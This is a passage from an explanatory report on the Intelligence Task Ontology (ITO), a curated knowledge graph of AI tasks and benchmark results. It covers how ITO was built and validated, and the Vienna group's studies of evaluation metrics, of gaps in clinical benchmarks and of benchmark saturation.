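# The Intelligence Task Ontology (ITO): a knowledge graph of AI tasks and benchmark results

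## How the knowledge graph was built

The Intelligence Task Ontology and Knowledge Graph (ITO) is a public database of artificial intelligence (AI) tasks, the benchmarks used to test systems on them, and the published scores. Kathrin Blagec, Adriano Barbosa-Silva, Simon Ott and Matthias Samwald built it at the Medical University of Vienna. They took their data from Papers with Code, a crowd-edited website of machine learning papers, code and benchmark results (it closed in July 2025), and spent months sorting it by hand. The first version came out in May 2020 and the last in September 2022, so ITO covers AI research up to about mid-2022.

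### Benchmarks, leaderboards and Papers with Code

A benchmark is a task with a fixed dataset and one or more metrics, which are numbers that score performance. Accuracy, for example, is the share of answers a model gets right. Since everyone runs the same test, a model from 2021 can be compared with one from 2016. Researchers call the best result on a benchmark up to a given date the state of the art, or SOTA, and a table that ranks the results is a leaderboard.

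*AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) describes a result by four items: the task, the dataset, the name of the metric and its value. One of its examples is EfficientNet-B7, an image model that scored 0.844 in "top 1 accuracy" on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This means that the model's first guess was right for 84.4% of the pictures. The task, dataset and metric name identify a leaderboard, and the value is the score entered on it. Every score in ITO began as a record of this kind.

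Papers with Code collected such records in bulk. Robert Stojnic, the head of a company called Atlas ML, created the site, which had more than 500 leaderboards by February 2019, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019). The project's scraping tool, *sota extractor*, copied some of the site's tables from NLP-progress (a hand-made list of results in language processing), a collection by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the official pages of a few benchmarks. Several thousand contributors added results by hand.

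Stojnic and others, by then at Facebook AI Research, tried to automate the work. Their program, AxCell, finds the results tables in a paper's source file, labels each cell as a model, a dataset or a metric, and matches each number to a leaderboard. In a test on leaderboards from the site, 37% of the complete records it proposed were right, and it found 23% of those it should have found. That was too inaccurate to run unattended, so the site used AxCell to make suggestions to human reviewers. Kardas and colleagues call annotation by hand laborious and error-prone too, and blame it for missing and misreported results. Any errors that remained on the site could enter ITO.

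### Purpose and funding

*A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes ITO and gives the database's main purpose as "meta-research", or research about research. The group wanted to query thousands of benchmarks at once to learn how AI researchers measure progress and which areas are moving. They already had two such studies, one on the metrics that papers report and one on gains across 16 areas of AI. They also expected people to use ITO as a shared vocabulary for labelling datasets, and developers to search it for a model that suits their problem.

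That last use was closer to the aim of the project's funder, netidee, an Austrian funding programme for internet projects that supported the work under the name "Web of AI". The final report, netidee's *Web of AI* (2022), starts from the idea that the web is becoming a marketplace of human and machine intelligence, where it is increasingly hard to keep track of what each AI service can do. With a formal model of AI tasks, providers could label their services so that others could find and combine them. But the practical uses the report lists are two further studies by the Vienna group and a clean-up of Papers with Code, whose team used ITO to improve the site's data, so neither database is independent of the other.

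The archive record of the last release, the Medical University of Vienna's *Intelligence Task Ontology and Knowledge Graph (ITO)* (2022), also lists funding from a European Commission grant for U-PGx, a project on fitting drug treatment to patients' genes. The grant fits the group's biomedical background, which probably explains some of the design. Biomedical researchers have long used formal ontologies, and the Vienna group applied their tools to AI.

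### From nested tables to a graph

Papers with Code already offered its data for download, but the raw files had problems that gave reason to convert them. They were in JSON, a text format of lists within lists. Michael Färber and David Lamprecht of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who later did their own conversion, found that the evaluation tables went up to 19 levels deep and contained a great deal of repetition (*Linked Papers With Code*, 2023). Models and authors appeared as text without identifiers, so a program could not reliably tell whether two entries meant the same thing.

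A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. Each link has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "this result – has input – this dataset". The Resource Description Framework (RDF) is a web standard for writing such links. An ontology adds general knowledge in the form of a formal, machine-readable system of classes and the relations between them. If the ontology defines image classification as a kind of vision process, software can work out that an image classification result is a vision result, even if nobody entered that fact. ITO's ontology is written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). Users query the graph in a language called SPARQL. A SPARQL query is essentially a pattern of links with gaps, and the database returns every way of filling them.

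A Python script first converted the Papers with Code data to RDF and OWL. The group kept the website's own classification for the top level of the task hierarchy because an established community had produced it and they could find no better-founded alternative. Blagec and Samwald then spent several months assigning each task and benchmark to its place in the hierarchy, using WebProtégé, a collaborative online ontology editor. They also merged the variant names that contributors had typed for the same metric, which for some metrics numbered more than 60. They borrowed classes and relations from established ontologies where suitable ones existed. For instance, "has input" and "has output" come from EDAM, an ontology of operations and data types in bioinformatics.

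The group could run the scripts again whenever Papers with Code had newer data. The scripts put new classes under a holding class named "Meta: Class requiring curation", and new metrics under a corresponding holding property, until a curator sorted them. A fresh import was therefore usable at once but partly unsorted. In the release list of BioPortal's *Intelligence Task Ontology* (2020), an entry in a public library of ontologies, four of the five trial versions released between 5 August and 24 September 2021 are labelled "contains uncurated data".

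Months of expert time are expensive, and language models can now attempt the same job. In *AutoOntologyBench*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents build ontologies from real knowledge sources and measured whether the ontologies helped with practical tasks. Adding these ontologies to document retrieval raised the success rate by 6.1 percentage points, but they still trailed an expert-derived reference ontology by 13.0 points. The experiment did not involve ITO, and the gap may close, but as of late 2026 expert sorting still seems to have some advantage over automation.

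### Tasks as processes

The central class in ITO is the "AI process", defined as a process that an AI system can carry out wholly or in part. Blagec and colleagues chose "process" over the more natural word "task" because existing ontologies define processes clearly but cover tasks much less well. The choice also makes it possible to link AI processes later to other kinds of processes, such as the steps of a scientific study or human cognitive processes.

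A benchmark result is an instance of such a process, just as the French presidential election of 2022 is an instance of an election. Each result is a particular event in which a model carried out the process on a dataset, yielding a measurement. Models and datasets are also instances, in separate branches called "Software" and "Data", and each metric is a property that attaches a number to a result.

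The process hierarchy has 16 parent classes at the top, including "Natural language processing", "Vision process" and "Audio process", with progressively narrower classes below. A class can have more than one parent. For example, ITO places image question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture, under both language and vision, so people studying either field can find it. Because the fields overlap, adding up the totals for the 16 areas counts some benchmarks twice. Blagec and colleagues considered this arrangement good enough for their intended uses and planned to split the hierarchy into several complementary axes later.

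### One result in the graph

Blagec and colleagues illustrate the structure with a result by DeBERTa-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a benchmark that ITO lists as "Words in Context". In this benchmark, introduced in *WiC* (2018), a model sees a noun or verb in two different contexts and has to decide whether it has the same meaning in both. The benchmark is part of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), DeBERTa-1.5B was the first model to beat the human average on SuperGLUE.

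In the graph, the result is an instance of the class for the Words in Context benchmark. That class falls under "Word sense disambiguation", the task of working out which meaning of a word is intended, which falls under "Natural language processing" and ultimately "AI process". The result also links to the dataset, the model and the article that reported the score. A metric property, which belongs to the hierarchy of metrics, holds the score, and the graph also records a date.

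A query could retrieve all results for natural language processing and its subtasks, on any dataset, whose metric is accuracy or one of its variants, sorted by date. A researcher could then find the years in which the most language benchmarks had a new best score, and check whether vision benchmarks improved in the same years. Because a leaderboard covers one task and one dataset, answering this question from leaderboards would require opening hundreds of them and deciding whether each counts as language, which ITO's curators have already done.

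Some of the decisions are open to dispute, including the filing of Words in Context under word sense disambiguation. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) distinguishes sharply between the two. In disambiguation, the model chooses from a fixed list of the word's possible senses. Words in Context instead poses a yes-or-no question with no list, so the model has to judge how fine a difference in meaning should count. ITO's filing is still defensible, since the makers of the dataset took their sentences from dictionaries and relied mainly on the sense distinctions in WordNet, a standard lexical database. But a query for progress in word sense disambiguation would return both kinds of test, and a yes-or-no question is much easier to get right by guessing.

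Queries that follow a model across tasks need more caution. The group describes carefully curating tasks and metrics but doesn't describe similar work on model names, so these queries probably depend on contributors having spelled a model's name the same way.

### Size

The 2022 paper describes version 1.01, which has 685,560 edges, or three-part links. It contains 1,100 classes of AI process and 1,995 properties for metrics. It also contains 26,495 benchmark results on 3,633 benchmark datasets, drawn from 7,649 papers published from 2000 to 2021.

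The 1,995 properties form a hierarchy, with general measures such as accuracy above their variants, so there are fewer than 1,995 distinct metrics. The 26,495 results average about seven per dataset. The famous benchmarks have far more than seven, so many of the others must have too few to trace a trend.

Blagec and colleagues date their latest import to August 2021, but BioPortal lists 16 June 2021 as the date of the Papers with Code export behind both version 1.0 and version 1.01. The group most likely imported the June file in August, in which case the data end about two months earlier than the paper suggests.

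### Validation

Blagec and colleagues evaluated ITO against the usual criteria for ontologies. They checked its consistency with ELK, a reasoner (a program that derives what follows from an ontology's definitions and flags contradictions). They then scanned it with OOPS!, a tool that looks for common design faults such as unconnected elements, missing labels and classes that are their own ancestors, and fixed the faults it found. To test whether the vocabulary was complete, they used ITO to annotate more than 450 biomedical datasets and benchmarks for a catalogue of clinical AI, and it had every concept they needed.

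All three tests check only the vocabulary. A graph could pass them with wrong scores in it, because a reasoner can't detect that someone typed an accuracy of 0.91 where the article had 0.81. The published validation doesn't report checking a sample of results against the original papers or measuring how often the two curators agreed on where a task belongs. The group cites its months of curation as evidence of accuracy, but that shows effort and doesn't give an error rate. The biomedical test is real evidence, but the same group built the ontology and did the annotating, in the field it knew best. The test also doesn't show how many published results are missing from the database. For completeness, the group relies on the size of Papers with Code and the number of its contributors.

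Every benchmark class in ITO has two direct parents, its task and a general class called "Benchmarking". Words in Context, for example, is both a kind of word sense disambiguation and a kind of benchmarking. This makes the hierarchy very wide, with 4,590 classes at its broadest level, and the double parentage affects the quality statistics. Blagec and colleagues concede that the design departs from best practice, but defend it because it made the graph easier to query. This seems reasonable, since a single short pattern fetches every benchmark in the database, and ITO's users were mostly going to be people counting benchmarks.

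### Releases

BioPortal lists 17 versions of ITO. Version 0.1 appeared on 13 May 2020, version 1.0 on 30 September 2021 and version 1.01 on 13 January 2022. Version 1.10 followed on 9 August 2022, with data that Papers with Code had exported on 30 July. Version 1.12, a minor fix, was released on 9 September 2022, and the university archived it on 20 September. No later release appears in the university's archive, on BioPortal or on the project's own page, OpenBioLink's *Intelligence Task Ontology and Knowledge Graph (ITO)*. The group had planned periodic imports and a more detailed treatment of areas such as language processing, but neither plan seems to have progressed after September 2022.

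The best copy of ITO to use is the full file from the archive or the project page. The copy on BioPortal has the class hierarchy but none of the results, because the site's browser could not handle them.

### Comparable databases

The project closest in purpose to ITO is AIcollaboratory, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Tracking AI* (2020), Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez object that a good result on one task does not show whether a system will do well on a similar one. They wanted to infer underlying abilities from many results, much as psychologists infer abilities from test scores, and they held that no single hierarchy of tasks is the true one. ITO, by contrast, has one hierarchy and does not try to measure abilities. AIcollaboratory stayed small. In *AI Watch* (2020), the same researchers counted 581 tasks and 6,720 results as of November 2019, and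 Papers with Code was among their main sources. When Blagec and colleagues considered AIcollaboratory as a source for ITO, they found that Papers with Code already covered the relevant data and that the project did not seem to be active. Martínez-Plumed and his colleagues had warned that many such initiatives lose funding or momentum and stop.

Linked Papers With Code, the conversion by Färber and Lamprecht, is much bigger than ITO and less selective. They present it as the first RDF knowledge graph to model machine learning research comprehensively, although ITO had by then been available in RDF for three years. Most of it is bibliographic data, and only 13,289 of its 376,557 papers have evaluations attached. Färber and Lamprecht put much of their work into linking authors and papers to other scholarly databases, and they do not report sorting the tasks or merging metric names by hand. Their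 graph is better for finding out who published what, while ITO is better for comparing fields of AI, as long as data up to mid-2022 are enough.

| Database | Data as of | Tasks | Results | Papers with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIcollaboratory | November 2019 | 581 | 6,720 | not given |
| ITO, version 1.01 | mid-2021 | 1,100 process classes | 26,495 | 7,649 |
| Linked Papers With Code | June 2023 | 4,267 | 52,519 | 13,289 |

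The three projects do not count in quite the same units, so the table is good for orders of magnitude only.

Newer projects have gone back to the raw records. Niels, a member of the open-source team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has been reviving Papers with Code with AI agents that read papers and generate leaderboards. For now, he verifies the results alone. EveryEvalEver, a community database led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, has fields for who ran a test, how they accessed the model and which settings they used. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that scores on nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points, depending partly on the software that runs it. ITO's main classes and properties do not describe such conditions, and sorting its data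 could not have supplied them. Two results from the same benchmark therefore appear equivalent in the graph, even if the researchers tested their models in quite different ways.

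## Which metrics AI papers report, and which clinical tasks benchmarks miss

The Vienna group first used ITO to study metrics. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) covers 32,209 results on 2,298 benchmark datasets. The results came from all 3,867 papers on Papers with Code that had a score attached in mid-2020, published from 2000 to 2020. Version 1.01 of ITO has fewer results though it is a year newer, so the two counts probably use different units, perhaps one entry per score in 2020 and one per model in 2021.

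### Cleaning up the metric names

The raw data contained 812 names for a much smaller number of metrics. F1, a common classification score, had the most names. Contributors had entered it under 63, including "F-Measure", "H-Mean" and "f1-score". F1 combines precision (the share of a model's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds).

Contributors had sometimes typed the name of a dataset ("Daily mail") or a word such as "Kitchen" or "Books" instead of a metric, so the curators had to look up the metric in the original paper.

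This left 187 metrics. The curators could not identify 271 names, such as "All" and "Test", and labeled them "Undetermined". Those names make up a third of the original list but may account for a much smaller share of the results, a figure the study does not give. Merging also couldn't restore details that contributors had left out. For example, many entries listed "AUC", the area under a curve, without specifying which of two commonly used curves it referred to.

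### What the counts showed

Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of the datasets. Precision was used for 16%, and F-measures, such as F1, for 13%. The site listed only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets, or 70.4% if variants of a metric are counted separately. Accuracy was the only metric for 83.1% of the datasets that used it.

No dataset used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), balanced accuracy or Cohen's kappa, which statisticians recommend as alternatives. Specificity, the share of actual negatives that a model correctly identifies, appeared once.

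These counts cover only what contributors entered on Papers with Code. Blagec and colleagues acknowledge that a paper might report four metrics and the contributor copy only one, so 77.2% probably overstates how often researchers rely on a single metric. The zero for MCC likewise reflects only what was entered on the website. Some papers in the period certainly reported MCC, because GLUE, a well-known set of language tests from 2018, uses it to score one of its tasks.

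### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A program that calls everyone healthy is useless, but it is right 950 times, so its accuracy is 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy in each class. The program is right about 100% of the healthy patients and 0% of the ill ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

MCC uses all four possible outcomes: ill patients called ill (true positives, TP), healthy patients called healthy (true negatives, TN), healthy patients called ill (false positives, FP) and ill patients called healthy (false negatives, FN).

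$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 (every answer wrong) to +1 (every answer right), and random guessing scores about 0. If a program never calls anyone ill, it has no true positives or false positives, so the formula gives 0/0 and the score is set to 0 by convention.

Now take a second program that finds 40 of the 50 ill patients but also raises 60 false alarms. Most doctors would much rather have this one, but its accuracy is lower:

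| Metric | Calls everyone healthy | Finds 40 of 50, with 60 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87% |
| F1, with "ill" as the positive class | 0 | 0.53 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.54 |

A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put the useless program first. F1 ranks the two programs correctly only when "ill" is the positive class. With "healthy" as the positive class, the useless program has an F1 of 0.97 and the better one 0.96.

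The study doesn't establish how often this happens on real benchmarks, because it counted metrics without checking class sizes. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when the classes are the same size. But unequal classes are common, and an experiment by Ferri and colleagues, which Blagec and colleagues cite, found very low correlations between metrics on such data. The 38% therefore probably includes many datasets where accuracy works well and an unknown number where it doesn't.

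Even when the classes are equal in size, accuracy also ignores a model's confidence. A correct answer given a probability of 51% gets the same credit as one given 99%. Measures such as the Brier score use these probabilities and reward models whose probabilities reflect their actual uncertainty.

### BLEU, ROUGE and a doubtful table

Translations and summaries are harder to score because many different texts can be good. Researchers usually compare the model's text with one or more reference texts written by people. *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance in natural language processing* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2022) looked at metrics of this kind on 491 datasets. The paper reworks part of the 2020 study and uses the same July 2020 data, so it isn't independent confirmation. The group also checked the patterns against partly sorted data from mid-2021 and found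 no change.

The most common of these metrics was BLEU, which IBM proposed in 2001 for machine translation. It measures the share of words and short word sequences in the model's text that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, usually measures how much of the reference occurs in the model's text.

Neither metric depends on meaning. If the reference is "The doctor stopped the drug", the sentence "The physician discontinued the medication" means the same thing but shares only the word "the" with it. "The drug stopped the doctor" is nonsense, yet it shares all five words and three of the four pairs of adjacent words.

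Critics have found that BLEU scores don't necessarily correlate well with human judgements of translation quality. ROUGE works poorly for summaries that paraphrase heavily and for transcripts with many speakers. Researchers have also used both metrics for tasks they weren't designed for, such as question answering. Better metrics existed by 2020. METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and related word forms, matched human judgements more closely than BLEU did in several comparisons. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words in context, did not appear in the data.

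The 2022 paper reports that 300 of the 491 datasets (61.1%) use BLEU, but that figure is probably wrong. The 2020 paper counts 13 datasets with METEOR, while the 2022 paper counts 39, exactly three times as many. GLEU also triples, from 3 datasets to 9 (1.8% of 491). All ten counts in the 2022 table of language metrics are divisible by three, which would happen by chance about once in 59,000 tables. The version published in the workshop proceedings *NLP-Power 2022* has the same numbers.

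The analysis most likely counted each dataset three times. In that case, BLEU was used on 100 datasets, or about 20%, and was still the most common language metric. But tripling doesn't explain every discrepancy. The paper's text gives 24 occurrences of ROUGE, while the table gives 114, or 38 after dividing by three. The text also reports that BLEU appeared alone in 80.2% of cases, but no whole number of datasets out of 300 or 100 gives that percentage. The counts for general metrics such as accuracy don't appear tripled, although the F-measure rises from 13% to 17% of the full dataset without explanation.

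A review of 769 machine translation papers by Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) provides better evidence of BLEU's dominance. Blagec and colleagues report that the review found 82.1% of papers used BLEU as their only metric. That figure covers only translation, where one would expect BLEU to be most widely used.

### Which clinical tasks had benchmarks

*Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022) compares the available benchmarks with the work that clinicians want to hand over to AI. ITO supplied part of the vocabulary for describing tasks, but the datasets came from a November 2020 search of the biomedical and computer science literature and from research competition websites.

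The search produced a catalogue of 450 datasets, of which 205 counted as benchmarks because they had a clear method of evaluation and were available to other researchers, if necessary after registration or a written request. Two authors, both medical doctors, then judged whether each task was clinically relevant. They called a benchmark directly relevant if it represented something clinicians do, such as answering a medical question, and indirectly relevant if it tested a component skill, such as extracting terms from clinical notes. Of the 135 clinically relevant benchmarks, 18 were directly relevant and 117 indirectly relevant.

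To gauge what clinicians want, the group used an earlier study by Frühwirt and Duckworth, who had collected thousands of expert ratings of how desirable it would be to automate various healthcare activities. The activities came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The group kept those that doctors commonly perform and that language technology could assist, then judged which benchmark tasks were directly relevant to each one. For example, they matched answering questions about images to "Process x-rays or other medical images" and information retrieval to "Review professional literature".

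Of the 15 activities that clinicians most wanted automated, 11 had no directly relevant benchmark. These included entering patient data, scheduling appointments, processing bills, ordering supplies and developing treatment plans. Seven of the 15 were administrative, and only one of those, writing reports, had any direct benchmarks. Processing medical images had nine, the most of any activity, although it ranked last of the 15 in desirability.

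The group suggests that administrative benchmarks are scarce because researchers prefer problems that bear directly on treatment, and because privacy rules keep hospital data out of public benchmarks. Those rules also limit what the study can show. A hospital may have tested a billing system on its own records, but the catalogue would not include those records as a benchmark if other researchers couldn't get them. The study covers only language tasks, including questions about images, so it leaves out areas such as plain image classification and surgical video. The group also relied on its own judgement to match benchmarks to activities, and a looser standard would have filled some of the gaps. But ten of the 15 activities had no directly or indirectly relevant benchmark, so the shortage doesn't depend much on how strict the standard is.

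In an informal review, Blagec and colleagues also found that some existing benchmarks were poor, with questions that no clinician would ask, such as "What is not pictured in this image?"

### Clinical benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continued to neglect administrative tasks after 2020. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare, 5% used real patient data and 0.2%, or about one study, tested administrative tasks.

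HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, mostly improved the scoring of medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the benchmark has 5,000 scenarios, which OpenAI wrote with 262 doctors from 60 countries. A language model grades each response against criteria that doctors wrote, so a good answer doesn't need to match the wording of a reference text. OpenAI found that the grader agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

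A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0 in April 2026. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, as Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 66.0, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*. The benchmark deliberately over-represents hard conversations, and about a third of its examples come from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, so the scores don't reflect performance in ordinary clinical work. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model can book an appointment or file a claim.

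MedHELM, a framework from Stanford and its partners, is closer to the Vienna study's approach because it starts from a list of medical tasks. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes 121 tasks in 22 subcategories, which 29 clinicians helped to refine. Its 37 benchmarks cover every subcategory, and five of the benchmarks concern administration and workflow. One of these tests whether models can assign billing codes to clinical notes, which fills one of the gaps from 2020. The nine models tested, which are now well behind the best, scored lowest on administration, at 0.53 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

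All 22 subcategories are covered, but 15 of them have only one benchmark. Fourteen of the datasets are private, to protect patients and keep the material out of training data. Outsiders can submit a model for testing but can't inspect the questions, so these 14 probably wouldn't have counted as benchmarks under the Vienna group's definition.

MedHELM also provides a small test of the criticism of ROUGE. It uses a jury of three language models to score free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. On 56 answers that clinicians had also rated, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.36 for a version of ROUGE and 0.44 for BERTScore, while the clinicians' agreement with each other was only 0.43. These results support the criticism of ROUGE, but 56 answers are too few to show whether the jury is better than BERTScore.

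Newer benchmarks test whether AI agents can complete healthcare paperwork from start to finish. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) simulates a patient record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. Its 135 tasks involve getting an insurer's approval for treatment, dealing with rejected claims and ordering medical equipment. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests similar work with 75 cases from US healthcare operations, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Together, these benchmarks cover at least two more activities that had no benchmarks in 2020: ordering equipment and processing healthcare paperwork.

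In April 2026, the best agent on HealthAdminBench completed 36.3% of the tasks. Another agent got 82.8% of the steps right, but a task has 12 or 13 steps on average and a single mistake fails it. Bedi and colleagues then trained an open model on 100 tasks, and it beat the best commercial agent by 14% on tasks it had not seen. This fits the Vienna group's view that a lack of suitable benchmarks was holding back clinical AI, since researchers made quick progress once they had realistic administrative tasks to train on.

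## The 2022 study of benchmark saturation

In their largest study with ITO, the Vienna group looked at how scores change over the life of a benchmark. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so near its ceiling that it can hardly measure further progress. It is stagnating when scores stop improving for any reason, however far they are from the ceiling. Researchers should replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but a stagnating benchmark may still be a good test that nobody has worked out how to pass.

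*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks and 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing. For each benchmark and metric, the researchers extracted the state-of-the-art (SOTA) trajectory, the series of successive best results. For some metrics, such as error rates, lower values are better, so they inverted these first. It was clear whether higher or lower values were better for 662 metrics. Another 87 were recorded both ways because of faulty data, and the researchers resolved these by hand.

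Only 51% of the benchmarks, or about 1,900, had results at three or more dates. Two dates are too few to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The end date of the data isn't entirely clear. The methods section gives the period as 2008 to mid-2021 but also cites a Papers with Code export from 30 July 2022. The first preprint had only 1,688 benchmarks, so the group probably updated the data before publication and left the older date in the text.

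### Three kinds of trajectory

Ott and colleagues describe three patterns. Their example of steady growth is ImageNet, where the best score kept rising over many years.

The study's example of saturation or stagnation is UCF101, a set of more than 13,000 video clips in which a model must recognise 101 kinds of human action. Soomro, Zamir and Shah introduced the dataset in *UCF101* (2012). They believed it was the hardest of its type, and their baseline method scored 44.5%. Later scores rose quickly and then levelled off.

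In the third pattern, scores stagnate and then jump. The example is PROTEINS, a set of 1,113 proteins that a model must sort into enzymes and non-enzymes. According to *Permutation Invariant Representations with Applications to Graph Deep Learning* (2022), 450 of them are enzymes, so a program that called every protein a non-enzyme would score about 60%.

The jump on PROTEINS may not be entirely due to better models. PROTEINS is a graph classification task, where the input is a network of linked parts. Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) warned in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* that experiments in this field often lacked rigour and were hard to reproduce. The dataset is also small. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points when measured on all 1,113 proteins, and nearly 4 points when measured on a held-out tenth of them.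 Neither paper examines the jump itself, so these are only reasons for caution.

A benchmark's pattern can also change after the data end. ImageNet was the study's example of steady growth, but Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) puts the best accuracy on it at 91% in 2021 and reports a gain of 0.1 percentage points in 2022, the year the study came out.

### How common each pattern was

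To count the patterns, the group used a self-organising map, a method that groups similar items without predefined groups. The map has a small number of nodes, each with a model curve that starts out random. The program picks a trajectory from the data, finds the node whose curve is closest to it, and moves that curve slightly towards the trajectory. It also moves the curves of neighbouring nodes, but by less. The program repeated this 50,000 times, then assigned each trajectory to the node whose curve it most resembled. The group chose such a narrow neighbourhood (0.3 of the distance between adjacent nodes) that the neighbours' curves would hardly have moved, so the method probably worked much like ordinary clustering.

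The map sorted 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks:

| Pattern | Example | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | ImageNet | 460 | 43% |
| Saturation or stagnation | UCF101 | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | PROTEINS | 241 | 22% |

The abstract's main claim is that a large fraction of benchmarks "quickly trended towards near-saturation". The clusters give this some support if 35% counts as a large fraction. But steady growth was the largest group, and the 35% is a share of trajectories rather than benchmarks. A benchmark with four metrics could contribute four trajectories, which would tend to look alike because a model that improves on one metric usually improves on the others.

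The bigger problem is that the clustering covered only 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks, about a sixth. The rest had too little data, and there is no good reason to think they would have split in the same proportions. Even if all 378 flattening trajectories had come from different benchmarks, those benchmarks would be only 10% of the collection.

The word "quickly" is also hard to justify from the clusters. The methods section describes converting trajectories to daily series, rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1, and resampling it to a common length. If the group prepared the clustered trajectories this way, "quickly" would mean early in the benchmark's recorded history, and a benchmark that flattened after six months would look the same as one that flattened after six years.

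The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?* covered the first preprint, which included 1,688 benchmarks and 406 tasks. The article reported that a majority of all benchmarks quickly stagnate or saturate. This is a stronger claim than the "large fraction" in the abstracts of both the preprint and the final paper, and the published clusters don't support it. Adding the burst group would raise the share to 57%, but those benchmarks improved sharply after stagnating for a while.

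The Decoder also described a third of the benchmarks as unused and therefore useless, because they had too few results at different dates. This goes too far, since a benchmark with results at two dates has had some use, and other people may have used it without anyone entering their scores on Papers with Code. The group estimated that Papers with Code held only about a third of SOTA results.

### The measure of relative improvement

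The group also wanted to compare gains across benchmarks with different metrics. Two points of accuracy and two points of BLEU, the translation score, are not the same amount of progress. They therefore expressed each step as a share of the trajectory's total gain:

$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

$R_i$ is the $i$-th result in the trajectory to set a new best, and $R_{i-1}$ is the one it beat. $A$ is the first result, which the group calls the anchor, and $M$ is the best result so far. $r_i$ is the relative improvement, and its values for one trajectory add up to 1.

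In *Drawing a map of global AI development*, Barbosa da Silva (2021) tried an earlier version of the formula on 115 language tasks. That version also scaled each trajectory by its own total, and it left out the first result because including it distorted comparisons between tasks. A first result can come from a crude baseline or an excellent model, so its size shows little about progress. The published formula uses the anchor only as the starting point.

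The weakness of the formula is that it contains no ceiling. Take two invented series of accuracy scores, in percent:

| | Results | Relative improvements | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark X | 50, 60, 62, 63 | 0.77, 0.15, 0.08 | 26% |
| Benchmark Y | 86, 96, 98, 99 | 0.77, 0.15, 0.08 | 93% |

Both series gain 13 points in steps of 10, 2 and 1, so their relative improvements are identical. Benchmark Y is close to saturation, while on benchmark X progress has slowed but models still get more than a third of the answers wrong. Relative improvements alone can't distinguish these two cases. Rescaling the trajectories from 0 to 1 discards the same information, so the 35% in the middle cluster must include both. The data therefore support the claim that the curves are flattening, but not that the benchmarks are at "near-saturation".

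Ott and colleagues had a reason to leave out the ceiling, since nobody knows it for most benchmarks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but wrong labels in a dataset can lower the practical limit, and a perfect score isn't a realistic target for a metric like BLEU. Setting a ceiling for each of several thousand benchmarks would have required a lot of guesswork. Still, they could have used 100% as a rough ceiling for the many accuracy trajectories and checked how many of the flat ones were near it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues propose a numerical index of saturation and note that the 2022 study describes the pattern without giving a criterion for it.

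New results can also change the relative improvements already calculated, because $M$ is the best result so far. If a new model scores 90% on benchmark X, the total gain becomes 40 points and the relative improvements become 0.25, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.68. The trajectory then shows stagnation followed by a burst, and some of the 378 flat trajectories may later change in the same way. Benchmark Y cannot, because it has only one point left to gain.

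The group averaged relative improvements by task and plotted them over time in a "global SOTA improvement map". In the first preprint, vision made most of the gains in the first half of the 2010s and language in the second half. Because every trajectory adds up to 1, such a map shows when a field made its gains but not how large they were.

### The lifecycle map

A second kind of map follows the benchmarks themselves. Ott explained it on the project's blog. Every year, each benchmark falls into one of four classes:

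- "New" benchmarks have their first results that year.
- Benchmarks "reporting SOTA" have a new best result. First results don't count.
- Benchmarks with "no SOTA/no result" are still active, but nobody has beaten the record.
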